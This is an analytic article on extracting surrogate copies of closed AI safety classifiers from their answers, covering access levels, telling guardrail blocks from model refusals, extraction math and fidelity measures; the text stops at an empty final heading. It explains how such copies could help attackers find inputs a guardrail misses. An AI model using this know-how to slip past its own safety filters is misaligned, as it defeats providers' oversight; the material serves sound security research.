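# Proxy Models of Closed Safety Classifiers: Copying a Hidden Guardrail's Scores and What the Copy Is Worth to an Attacker

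## What a closed safety classifier does and what its answers reveal

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a machine-learning model that judges whether a text or image breaks a content policy. Companies use one or more of these classifiers alongside the separate language model that writes a chatbot's answers, to block requests or answers they do not want to serve. When a classifier is closed, outsiders can send it inputs, directly or through a chatbot, but they cannot download it or look inside.

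Each reply still carries some information about the hidden model. An outsider who collects enough replies can train a local model to give similar answers. Security researchers call the local model a surrogate or proxy, and the hidden classifier the target. The outsider can study the surrogate at leisure, and the target may share some of its mistakes. How much the outsider can learn depends on what the classifier does with an input and how much of that shows in the reply.

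### Where the classifier sits

A safety classifier can check the user's prompt before the language model receives it, or check the model's answer afterward. Many services do both. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system in Azure OpenAI that runs the prompt and the completion (the model's answer) through a set of classification models. The caller gets an error if the prompt fails, or a marker showing that a filter removed some or all of the answer.

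OpenAI also offers its moderation model as a separate service. A developer sends in text or an image, gets a judgement back, and chooses how their application responds. OpenAI tells developers to treat the results as signals for their own policy and warns against using them to block content automatically.

Anthropic's system is more complicated. An earlier version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as it appears, together with the prompt that led to it. Because this takes more compute, the paper then split the work into a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges (about 10% in one version) to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. In the production version, the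 first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the language model computes internally while it writes. Anyone copying such a system from outside is therefore copying the joint decision of several models, one of which works from data the copier cannot see.

### From score to decision

A classifier typically produces a score between 0 and 1 for each category of its policy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, among them harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. The model returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each, plus one overall flag.

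The system flags an input if *s*ₖ ≥ *t*ₖ for at least one category *k*, where *s*ₖ is the input's score in that category and *t*ₖ is the category's threshold. For example, a toy classifier for a web forum might have two categories, insults (threshold 0.70) and advertising (threshold 0.50). A post that scores 0.62 for insults and 0.10 for advertising gets through. If the forum's owner lowers the insult threshold to 0.60, the same post gets blocked, although the model and its scores have not changed.

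Some providers report coarser results. Microsoft's filter assigns content one of four severity levels (safe, low, medium or high) in each of four categories. The default filter for text models from Microsoft's catalogue acts on content rated medium or high.

OpenAI describes a score as the model's confidence, but it isn't quite a probability, because nothing guarantees that 80% of the inputs scored 0.8 break the policy. Scores can also change, since OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. A surrogate trained on scores from before an upgrade may need it too.

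### Error rates

Suppose the forum's owner has 1,000 posts that people have labelled, 100 as harmful and 900 as harmless. For simplicity, suppose also that the owner uses one score with one threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 90% | 3% | 10% |
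| 0.8 | 70 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 70% | 1% | 30% |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake. The pass rate, which papers on attacks call the guardrail attack success rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier misses, or one minus the true positive rate. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

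Most real traffic is harmless, so even a false positive rate of 3% can block many more harmless posts than harmful ones. If one in 1,000 posts is harmful, the lower threshold blocks 900 harmful posts and 29,970 harmless ones out of every million, so about 97% of its blocks are mistakes. Providers therefore tend to decide how many refusals they can tolerate, then choose a threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that an early version refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They report that the final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

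That 0.05% is a flag rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out, for its own monitoring data, that block rates are not error rates, which require examples with known labels. The figure means that at most 5 in every 10,000 exchanges were wrongly blocked, but it doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges got through.

A classifier's results on labelled tests vary widely with the prompts they contain. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.00% for its guardrail on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as a pupil's question about how not to "bomb" a test. Comparing this rate with Anthropic's flag rate, which is one-eightieth as high, means little because XSTest deliberately uses prompts likely to confuse a classifier.

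Accuracy also varies between categories within one model. OpenAI measures its moderation model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The model reaches 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. Fidelity measures how often a surrogate agrees with the target, whether or not the target is right, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity would be just as weak on threatening harassment.

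### Four levels of access

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, call a model "white-box" if users can download it for local use and "black-box" if they can only query it. Some guardrails, such as WildGuard and Llama Guard, are white-box because their makers released the full parameters. Anyone who downloads one can compute exact scores for any number of inputs without anyone else counting the queries. They can also compute the input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. A surrogate adds little for an outsider who already has the original.

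Someone with black-box access to scores can't see the classifier's parameters but still gets a lot of information from each reply. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns 13 scores per input for free. Scores show how far an input is from the threshold. If two posts on the toy forum score 0.91 and 0.74 for insults, the forum blocks both, but only someone who sees the scores knows that the second was much closer to the threshold.

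A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information per query, showing only which side of the threshold an input fell on. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed this kind of access in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* because it is more realistic, and accepted that labels encode less of what a model has learned than scores do. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy models from labels alone, though some models took up to 100 times as many queries.

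Real services often return more than a bare label but less than a full score. Four severity levels give at most two bits of information per category. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes a classifier refusal that includes the name of the policy area, so the caller receives both a label and a category.

An outsider who can only use the finished chatbot sees the least of the classifier, and may not even be able to choose its input. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, where the outsider chooses exactly what the model receives, from indirect ones, where an unknown processing step changes the input first. A classifier that reads the chatbot's answers is an extreme case of indirect access, because the outsider writes the prompt but the language model writes the text that the classifier judges.

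### Who refused?

Developers also train language models to decline harmful requests, so a chatbot's refusal may come from the classifier or from the language model's own training. The two kinds of refusal can look identical to someone who sees only the chatbot's replies.

Some providers show programmers where a refusal came from. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three cases: a classifier's refusal carries its own stop code, a failed input check returns an error, and the language model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Someone using an app built on that service sees only what the app's developer passes on. An answer is better evidence of the classifier's decision than a refusal, since it normally means that no classifier blocked it. But when Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error notice in the response data.

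An outsider who treats every refusal as the classifier's can mislabel more than half of them. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a text-only guardrail in front of two language models, with 100 harmful prompts per condition. They could count the guardrail's blocks separately from the models' own refusals because they controlled the pipeline and each block replaced the model's answer with a fixed sentence. When the guardrail received the prompts as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30, and the language models refused another 34 to 44 that it had let through. The guardrail therefore accounted for 41–45% of all refusals.

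The share was 0% when the harmful content was in a part of the input that the guardrail does not read. It rose to 99% when the evaluators showed the guardrail the plain request behind a disguised prompt, which no deployed guardrail could see. In another comparison, one system refused all 100 prompts, with 99 of the refusals coming from the guardrail. The other system refused 91 of 100, and none of those refusals came from the guardrail. A surrogate trained on those 91 refusals would copy the language model's behavior, not the guardrail's.

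Outsiders can now, it seems, often tell whether a refusal came from the guardrail or the model. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026), a paper from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, reports a method for doing this using only what a system returns to its callers. On prompts it had not seen, the method reached an average F1 score of 98%. (F1 combines the share of refusals attributed to the guardrail that really came from it with the share of the guardrail's refusals that the method found.) The method also detected the presence of a guardrail with 100% accuracy.

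Mindgard's summary, *Behind the Refusal* (2026), reports a test of 162 configurations that combined nine guardrails, six styles of blocking and three language models. Separation was perfect for five of the nine guardrails. By contrast, a language model that judged only from the text of the responses reported a guardrail in 33% of the control cases that had none. The 100% is less broad than it sounds because the 162 configurations reuse a much smaller set of parts, and a provider that made its blocks resemble its model's refusals might do better than the six styles tested. Still, a provider should probably not count on this ambiguity to protect its classifier. An outsider who can tell blocks from refusals gets slightly noisy yes-or-no labels from the classifier, though still no scores, instead of seeing only what the whole system does.

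### The surrogate and the chain of claims

Copying a model through its answers predates today's chatbots. Tramèr and colleagues named it model extraction and tested it on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for victims. With 650 to 4,013 queries, they made copies that matched the originals on every input they tested. One motive they gave was a "stepping stone to evasion", since a copy of a model that detects spam or malware helps an attacker avoid detection. Papernot and colleagues trained a "substitute" on labels alone and found that inputs which fooled it often fooled the hosted target as well. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites both papers for the point that extraction makes other attacks possible.

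The models that Tramèr and colleagues copied exactly from those services were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are among the simplest in machine learning. One version of Anthropic's second-stage classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a full language model. Results from copying the simpler models may not carry over to a classifier like this.

The case that surrogates threaten closed safety classifiers rests on four claims. The first is that an outsider can learn from the target's answers with few enough queries to afford them and to escape the provider's notice. The second is that the resulting copy is close to the target, on some stated measure and on inputs that matter.

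The third claim is that errors transfer, meaning that the target also misses any harmful input the surrogate misses. High agreement between the two does not guarantee this. At the lower threshold, the toy forum classifier misses 10 harmful posts in a set of 1,000. A surrogate that agrees with it on 97% of the posts disagrees on 30, and those 30 could include all 10 misses, in which case the surrogate would share none of them.

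The last claim is that a surrogate reduces the total work of finding errors. It gives its owner the input gradients that a closed service withholds, and using these is supposed to take less work than trying many inputs and keeping the ones that work. For the claim to hold, the gradients must save more queries and computing than were used to build the copy.

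## Learning a copy from a classifier's answers

Model extraction is supervised learning in which the target model supplies the labels. Normally, a developer collects examples that people have labelled and adjusts a model's parameters until its answers match the labels. An outsider copying a classifier collects unlabelled inputs, sends them to the target, and uses its replies as the labels. Nobody has to decide whether a post is an insult, because the surrogate only needs to match the target's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

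### The loss function

Training needs a number, called the loss, for how far the surrogate's answers are from the target's. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. For one input and one category, let *s* be the target's score and *q* the surrogate's. Then

*L* = −[*s* ln *q* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *q*)].

The outsider averages *L* over all the queried inputs and adjusts the surrogate's parameters in small steps to reduce that average. If the classifier scores several categories separately, the outsider sums the losses for each category.

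If the target returns only a label, *s* is 1 for a flagged input and 0 for any other. The loss for a flagged input is −ln *q*, which keeps falling as *q* approaches 1. If the target returns a score, the loss is lowest when *q* = *s*, so training moves the surrogate's score toward the target's exact score.

The pull on the surrogate's log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), is proportional to *s* − *q*. The two forum posts score 0.91 and 0.74 for insults, both above the threshold of 0.70. If an untrained surrogate gives each post 0.80, training on labels pulls its score upward for both posts with a strength of 0.20. Training on scores pulls it upward with a strength of 0.11 for the first post and downward with a strength of 0.06 for the second. The label for the second post therefore pulls the surrogate away from the target's score.

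### Why scores teach more per query

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used this kind of training for a harmless purpose in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, compressing a large model into a small one that needs less compute to run. They argued that much of what a model has learned is in the scores it gives to wrong answers. For example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot, and the label "car" alone doesn't include this information.

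Their speech-recognition experiment shows how much this can matter when data are scarce. A model trained on the full training set with hard labels classified 58.9% of test frames (short slices of audio) correctly. With only 3% of the data, accuracy was 44.5% using hard labels and 57.0% using scores from a model trained on the full set. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) also reports that small networks are more accurate when trained on scores, and that the advantage is bigger when the network has more digits to tell apart.

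An attacker can need even fewer queries when the classifier returns more than scores. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use a model's explanations of its own answers. It cites an experiment on handwritten digits in which 10 queries that returned input gradients produced a copy with 95% accuracy, the same as 1,000 queries that returned labels. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday warn that many such comparisons change the training method as well as the type of answer. The commercial safety classifiers described earlier return scores, severity levels or labels, but not gradients.

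### Recovering a classifier with one feature

A very simple target can be copied exactly, without any gradual training. Suppose a toy classifier judges posts by one feature, *x*, the share of a post's words that appear on a list of insults. It is a logistic regression, so its score is

*s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*wx* + *b*)).

The outsider knows this formula but not the slope *w* or the intercept *b*. Converting a score *s* to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), gives the straight line *wx* + *b*.

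A post with *x* = 0 scores 0.119, which is −2 in log-odds, so *b* = −2. A post with *x* = 1 scores 0.731, or 1 in log-odds. The line rises by 3 between the two, so *w* = 3. The score crosses 0.5 where 3*x* − 2 = 0, at *x* = 0.667. Two exact scores are therefore enough to recover the entire classifier, along with its boundary at any other threshold. (At a threshold of 0.7, for example, the boundary is at about *x* = 0.949.)

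An outsider who sees only labels needs more queries. With a threshold of 0.5, the same two posts show only that the boundary lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The outsider can then test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. For example, the post at 0.5 passes, the one at 0.75 doesn't, and the one at 0.625 passes. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width.

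The slope remains unknown even then, because a classifier with a slope of 30 and an intercept of −20 would give every post the same label as the original. Training on the labels with cross-entropy doesn't recover the slope. A steeper curve always fits perfectly separated labels slightly better, so the slope would keep growing for as long as training continued.

### From two parameters to millions

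A logistic regression with *d* features has log-odds *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*, with *d* + 1 unknowns. Each exact score gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 scores are enough if the equations are linearly independent. Tramèr and colleagues recovered logistic regressions for several public data sets this way, using 41 queries on average. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. A method that used only labels, searching for the boundary along each feature, took about 2,050 queries on average.

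Even a small neural network is harder to copy. For one with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that matched the original on 98.17% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised the match to 99.96%. The equations for a neural network aren't linear, so a solver can get stuck on parameters that fit the answers fairly well but are wrong.

This approach won't work for a classifier built on a large language model. BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018, has about 340 million parameters, so at one equation per score an outsider would need at least 340 million queries. Even then, the answers wouldn't determine the parameters, because many different settings compute the same function. (In a common type of network, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged.) The outsider also can send only text, so they can't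 freely set the numbers inside the network, whereas they could freely set *x* in the toy example.

A copy doesn't need the same parameters if it gives the same answers. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call a copy "functionally equivalent" if it agrees with the target on every possible input. They prove that making such a copy can be infeasible even when the target is a tiny network. A network with two layers and 3*k* hidden neurons can output zero on all but a fraction 1/*p*^*k* of its inputs, where *p* is the number of values a feature can take. With 256 values and 12 neurons, finding an input with a nonzero output takes on the order of four billion queries.

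They also cite a proof that the number of examples needed to learn a network with random weights grows exponentially with the network's depth. The proof covers a broad family of learning methods, including standard neural-network training.

These are worst cases, and real classifiers are probably much more regular. Copying can be far easier when the target is assumed to have some regularity. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Liu and Moitra that any "low-rank" language model can be learned in polynomial time. A low-rank model is roughly one whose predictions depend on the preceding text through a limited number of factors. Liu and Moitra's method needs a particular kind of query about how text continues, which a classifier's interface doesn't offer.

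Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of real two-layer networks directly. On handwritten digits, their copies agreed with the originals on every test image for networks of up to 50,000 parameters, and on 99.98% of images at 100,000 parameters. The method needed about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries, and each answer had to include the network's raw outputs at very high precision. They explain that it doesn't extend to deeper networks, where small numerical errors in one layer produce larger ones in the next. An attacker who wants to copy a modern safety classifier therefore has to train the copy on examples.

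### Distilled query sets

The number of examples needed to train a copy depends heavily on which examples are used. A distilled query set is a small set of inputs chosen to represent a much larger one. It can work because large datasets are redundant. If two posts are almost the same, the target's answer to the second adds almost nothing to its answer to the first.

As a rough rule from learning theory, the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of independent examples. Halving the gap takes four times as many examples, and repeated examples don't count toward *n*. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, work out the effect of repeated examples for models that generate text or images. In their simplest case, an outsider who gets the same 1,000 outputs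 on each of 50 accounts has 50,000 outputs, but they teach the copy no more than 1,000 would. The bound on the gap is then about seven times as large as with 50,000 independent outputs.

Removing redundant inputs is safe only if the remaining ones still cover everything the target treats differently. Active learning tries to ensure this by using the answers so far to choose the next query, often an input on which the surrogate is least certain. The repeated halving in the toy example is a simple form of active learning, and its ten queries give the same precision as about a thousand evenly spaced ones.

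The advantage of active learning over choosing inputs at random seems to shrink as models become more complex. Tramèr and colleagues used active learning to copy linear classifiers from labels, and the copies matched the originals on over 99% of tested inputs after an average of 827 queries. For neural networks, it gave little benefit over random inputs, at least with the numbers of queries they tried.

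Unlabelled data can also replace some of the answers. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They used a method called MixMatch, which also trains the copy on its own guesses for images without answers. With 250 answers, the copy agreed with the target on 88.8% of test images. Training on answers alone gave 53.6% agreement with 250 answers and 87.4% with 4,000. However, the outsider in this experiment had all 50,000 of the target's training images, without the labels. A company that keeps its classifier secret is unlikely to publish its training images.

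Shrinking a query set can easily remove a rare category. Suppose an outsider has 1,000 posts, 20 of them about self-harm, and keeps 40 at random. There is a 44% chance that none of the 20 is kept. Careful selection would do better, but the outsider has to know which categories exist, and may not know about the unusual cases within each.

Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on a large network's scores for handwritten digits, but left every 3 out of the training images. The small network still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, because the large network's scores for other digits reflected how much each image looked like a 3. Adjusting one parameter, the small network's general tendency to answer "3", raised this to 996.

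The result is surprisingly good, but the experimenters chose the adjustment using the test set, which contained threes. An outsider with no examples of a category couldn't make that adjustment. And if the large network had returned only labels, they would have given no information about the missing digit. By analogy, a surrogate of a safety classifier might learn something about a missing category from the low scores other texts get for it, but it would probably flag too few of the texts that belong there.

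A small set of typical examples also gives little information about the region near the threshold. In the toy example, posts at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 were enough only because the outsider knew the curve was logistic. A flexible neural network can fit both ends and cross the threshold almost anywhere in between. Ordinary tests may not reveal that the crossing is in the wrong place. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that their copies of one type of model did better on test data than on inputs drawn at random from the whole range, apparently because test inputs tended to lie far from the boundary.

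### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a copy's fidelity, the probability that its label matches the target's, from its accuracy, the probability that its label is correct. If the forum's classifier blocks a harmless post about "killer deals", a surrogate that lets the post through is more accurate on that post but less faithful to the target. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. Someone who wants a free replacement for a paid service needs accuracy on ordinary inputs, while someone looking for the target's mistakes needs fidelity on unusual ones.

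A model can reach high fidelity to a target classifier without querying it. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier that Facebook had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. After about 1.3 million queries, their larger copy reached a fidelity of 96.24%, on a measure that takes account of each model's five most likely labels. But a network of the same design reached 95.11% by learning from the public labels for those images, with no queries to the target. Two competent classifiers will agree on most inputs because both are right. The fidelity of a safety classifier's surrogate therefore also means little unless it is compared with that of an ordinary classifier trained on public data.

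In another experiment, they tested how faithful a copy can be if the outsider knows everything about how the target was trained. They repeatedly trained models on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, using the same data and settings each time. Only chance factors differed between runs, such as each model's random starting values and the order of the training examples.

| Inputs | Agreement with different random choices | Agreement with the same random choices |
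| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Images altered to fool the target | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Agreement was below 100% even with the same random choices, because graphics chips don't always produce identical results for the same calculation. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* concludes that learning-based copying can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity here, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites that figure as the highest the earlier study reached.

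Jagielski and colleagues also reached 97.6% agreement on pictures of house numbers, so 93.4% is not a general ceiling. The target was right 97.4% of the time on house numbers, compared with about 90% on clothing, and copies will presumably agree more on easier tasks. The fall from 93% on ordinary images to 67% on altered ones is probably more relevant to safety classifiers, since an attacker wants inputs that the target gets wrong. But that result comes from one experiment on one small data set, and on images rather than text.

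### Copying text classifiers

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) studied a case closer to that of a safety classifier. They trained target models on top of BERT-large for four language tasks, then copied them by training the same public BERT model on the targets' answers, without access to the original training data. The queries were either random sequences of words or text from Wikipedia, with simple adjustments for tasks that take two pieces of text. At the prices of the time, the most expensive copy would have cost about $500.

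The table shows the results for the three classification tasks. The sentiment task is to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, and the inference task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Agreement is fidelity on the original test inputs.

| Task | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, random words | Copy's accuracy, Wikipedia text | Agreement, Wikipedia text |
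| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Inference | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | 76.1% | not tried | 72.7% | 84.7% |

Sentiment was the easiest task to copy and is the most like content moderation, since it takes one text and gives one of two answers. With a tenth of the original queries, about 6,700, the copy reached 89.6% accuracy, and with ten times the original number it did not improve on 91.4%. For inference, a tenth of the queries gave only 68.0%. A small query set may therefore be enough to copy a simple policy, but not one that depends on how parts of a text relate to each other.

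Krishna and colleagues point out that agreement was only slightly higher than accuracy in most cases, and they take low agreement on the fourth task, finding answers in a passage, as a sign that the copies were not equivalent to their targets. But the sentiment figures suggest that the copy picked up many of the target's mistakes. Two models that are both wrong must agree when there are only two possible answers, so the three percentages for Wikipedia text imply that the target and the copy were both wrong on 5.2% of the test inputs, about three-quarters of the 6.9% that the target got wrong. Some of that overlap would exist without copying, because some reviews are hard for every model.

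Labels were almost as useful as scores. When the sentiment target returned only labels, the copy's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% and its agreement from 94.9% to 94.2%. The losses on the other two tasks were also small, and agreement on the yes-or-no questions rose slightly. Labels did better than scores in a more recent test by Wang and Luan, who copied a medical image classifier using unrelated pictures as queries. The copy was 40.15% accurate when trained on labels and 37.06% accurate when trained on scores.

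This may be consistent with the speech-recognition result, in which scores helped a great deal. Hinton and colleagues saw that benefit when they trained on only 3% of their data, whereas Krishna and colleagues sent tens or hundreds of thousands of queries for two of their three tasks and started from a pretrained language model. With enough queries, labels alone may show where the boundary is. Both later comparisons also measure only whether the copy's final label is correct or matches the original classifier's, so they don't show whether training on scores makes the copy reproduce those scores more closely.

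The pretrained starting point strongly affected how well the copy performed. On the passage task, a copy built on BERT-large using Wikipedia queries reached an F1 score of 86.1, where F1 gives partial credit for overlapping answers. A smaller network without such pretraining reached only 58.9. Knowing the target's exact design mattered less. On the inference task, copies that started from BERT-large did better than those that started from the smaller BERT-base, even when the target was a BERT-base model. Publicly available language models have improved greatly since 2019, which should help copiers, but the classifiers they might want to copy have grown as well.

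Recent work on copying whole chatbots still uses the same basic method. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six current techniques, three of which simply train a local model on the target's responses. The other three change the training objective, for example by training the local model to prefer the target's response to its own. These changes probably matter less for copying a safety classifier, which returns only a label or a few numbers. *DualBreach* (2025), which studies attacks on chatbots protected by guardrails, either trains a proxy to imitate a closed guardrail or uses an openly available one in its place.

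Outsiders can also learn to predict a guardrail's mistakes without copying the guardrail. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a model that takes an input and a guardrail's decision and predicts whether the decision is wrong. The model is meant for defensive use, to identify decisions that a system shouldn't rely on. Unlike model extraction, this method requires people to label the data, because training uses the correct answer for each example as well as the guardrail's decision.

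The experiments used three openly available guardrails as stand-ins for closed ones, with up to 6,000 examples from each data source. Each guardrail needed its own predictor, because the three made different mistakes on the same inputs. The predictors improved results least for the most accurate guardrails.

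## What it means to match a score distribution

A surrogate can resemble its target in several ways, and researchers can easily measure one and claim another. The two models might give similar scores overall, so that charts of their scores look alike. They might give similar scores to each input. Or they might make the same decisions near the threshold, where a small difference in score changes the outcome. Models that score each input similarly also have similar scores overall, but models with similar scores overall can still score individual inputs differently. Neither kind of similarity guarantees the same decisions near the threshold.

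### Similar scores overall

The total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute it for two classifiers, an evaluator can divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bands and count the share of inputs that each model puts in each band. If the target puts a share *p*ᵢ of the inputs in band *i* and the surrogate puts a share *q*ᵢ there, then

TVD = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

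A TVD of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap. Suppose the forum's classifier gives 80% of posts a score in the lowest quarter of the scale, 10% in the second quarter, 6% in the third and 4% in the highest, while a surrogate's shares are 78%, 11%, 8% and 3%. The differences add up to 6 percentage points, and the TVD is half of that, or 0.03.

The TVD is also the largest difference between the two models' shares of scores in any combination of bands. In the example, the lowest and highest bands together hold 84% of the target's scores and 81% of the surrogate's, and no other combination differs by more than these 3 points. So if the threshold lies on the edge of a band, the two models' flag rates can't differ by more than 3 points.

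For yes-or-no decisions there are only two bands, flagged and passed, and the TVD is the difference between the flag rates. Suppose the target flags 60 of 1,000 posts and a surrogate flags a different 60. Both models flag 6% of posts, so the TVD is 0, even though the surrogate flags none of the posts that the target flags. The same can happen with full scores. If the surrogate's scores were the target's scores shuffled among the posts, the two charts would be identical and the TVD would still be 0.

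One can also compute a TVD for each input, between the probabilities that the two models assign to "flag" and "pass", and then average the results. If one treats the scores as probabilities, the TVD for one input is the absolute difference between the two scores. This average compares the models input by input, so it would expose the surrogate with the shuffled scores. A paper that reports a TVD therefore has to state which kind it is reporting.

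### The same decision on each input

The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which both models make the same decision. In the example where the models flag two separate sets of 60 posts, they disagree on 120 posts and agree on 880, so the rate is 88%. The surrogate missed every post the target flagged, and the rate is high only because both models pass most posts. A model that never flags anything would have a higher agreement rate, 94%.

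Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If the target flags a share *a* of the inputs and the surrogate flags a share *b*, two models deciding independently at those rates would agree on a share

*p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

With an observed agreement rate of *p*ₒ, kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. When both models flag 6% of posts, chance agreement is 88.72%. The table compares four surrogates of a target that flags 60 posts in 1,000.

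| Surrogate | TVD of decisions | Agreement | Kappa | Target's flags found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags 60 different posts | 0 | 88% | −0.06 | 0% |
| Never flags anything | 0.06 | 94% | 0 | 0% |
| Flags 60 posts, 30 of them shared | 0 | 94% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Flags 60 posts, 54 of them shared | 0 | 98.8% | 0.89 | 90% |

The second and third surrogates have the same agreement with the target, although one is useless and the other finds half of what the target flags. The useless one has the worst TVD, but the other three all have the same TVD.

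One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common flagged inputs are in the test. If a surrogate flags 90% of what the target flags and 5% of what the target passes, its agreement on the forum's 1,000 posts is 94.7% and its kappa is 0.64. On a test set in which the target flags half of the inputs, the same surrogate's agreement falls to 92.5%, but its kappa rises to 0.85. The two underlying rates (90% and 5%) are probably more useful than any single summary because they don't change with the mix of inputs.

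Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity as the probability that two models give similar answers to the same input, when inputs are drawn from a stated distribution. The evaluator chooses that distribution and decides what counts as similar, so matching labels is only one case. A TVD between two overall score distributions doesn't meet this definition under any choice, because it doesn't compare the two models' answers input by input.

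### The same order

Agreement and kappa need only decisions. If the target returns scores, an evaluator can also test whether the two models rank inputs in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation does this by replacing each score with its rank. For *n* inputs without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between an input's ranks under the two models. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

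Here are five forum posts with scores from the target and two surrogates. The threshold is 0.70.

| Post | Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Surrogate A has a perfect rank correlation, but its scores are off by 0.21 on average and it flags neither of the posts that the target flags. Lowering its threshold to 0.42 would make its flags match the target's on all five posts. Surrogate B has the same set of scores as the target, so the TVD is 0. Its scores are off by only 0.016 on average, and its rank correlation is 0.9. But it passes post 2 and flags post 3, while the target does the opposite, and no change of threshold can fix both errors. At the original threshold, each surrogate agrees with the target on three of the five posts.

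A high rank correlation is therefore evidence that the models order inputs alike, and suggests that some threshold might make their decisions match. It gives little assurance about the inputs that matter most on a forum where 94% of posts pass, because it mostly compares pairs of harmless posts, where small differences in score, such as whether a recipe gets 0.01 or 0.02 for insults, don't matter.

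*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists rank correlation, AUC and R² as possible measures of fidelity for surrogates built to explain a model's predictions. When the target's decisions serve as the labels, the AUC is the chance that the surrogate scores a randomly chosen flagged input above a randomly chosen passed one. R² is the share of the variation in the target's scores that the surrogate reproduces.

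A copy can have a high R² against its target and still lose what made the target worth copying. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compared neural networks that predict numbers with simpler surrogates fitted to their outputs. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost the network's accuracy gains over simpler models. In several cases, they did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. A safety classifier is a different kind of model, but the mechanism could well be the same: easy cases account for most of the variation, and any reasonable model gets those right.

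### The same decisions near the threshold

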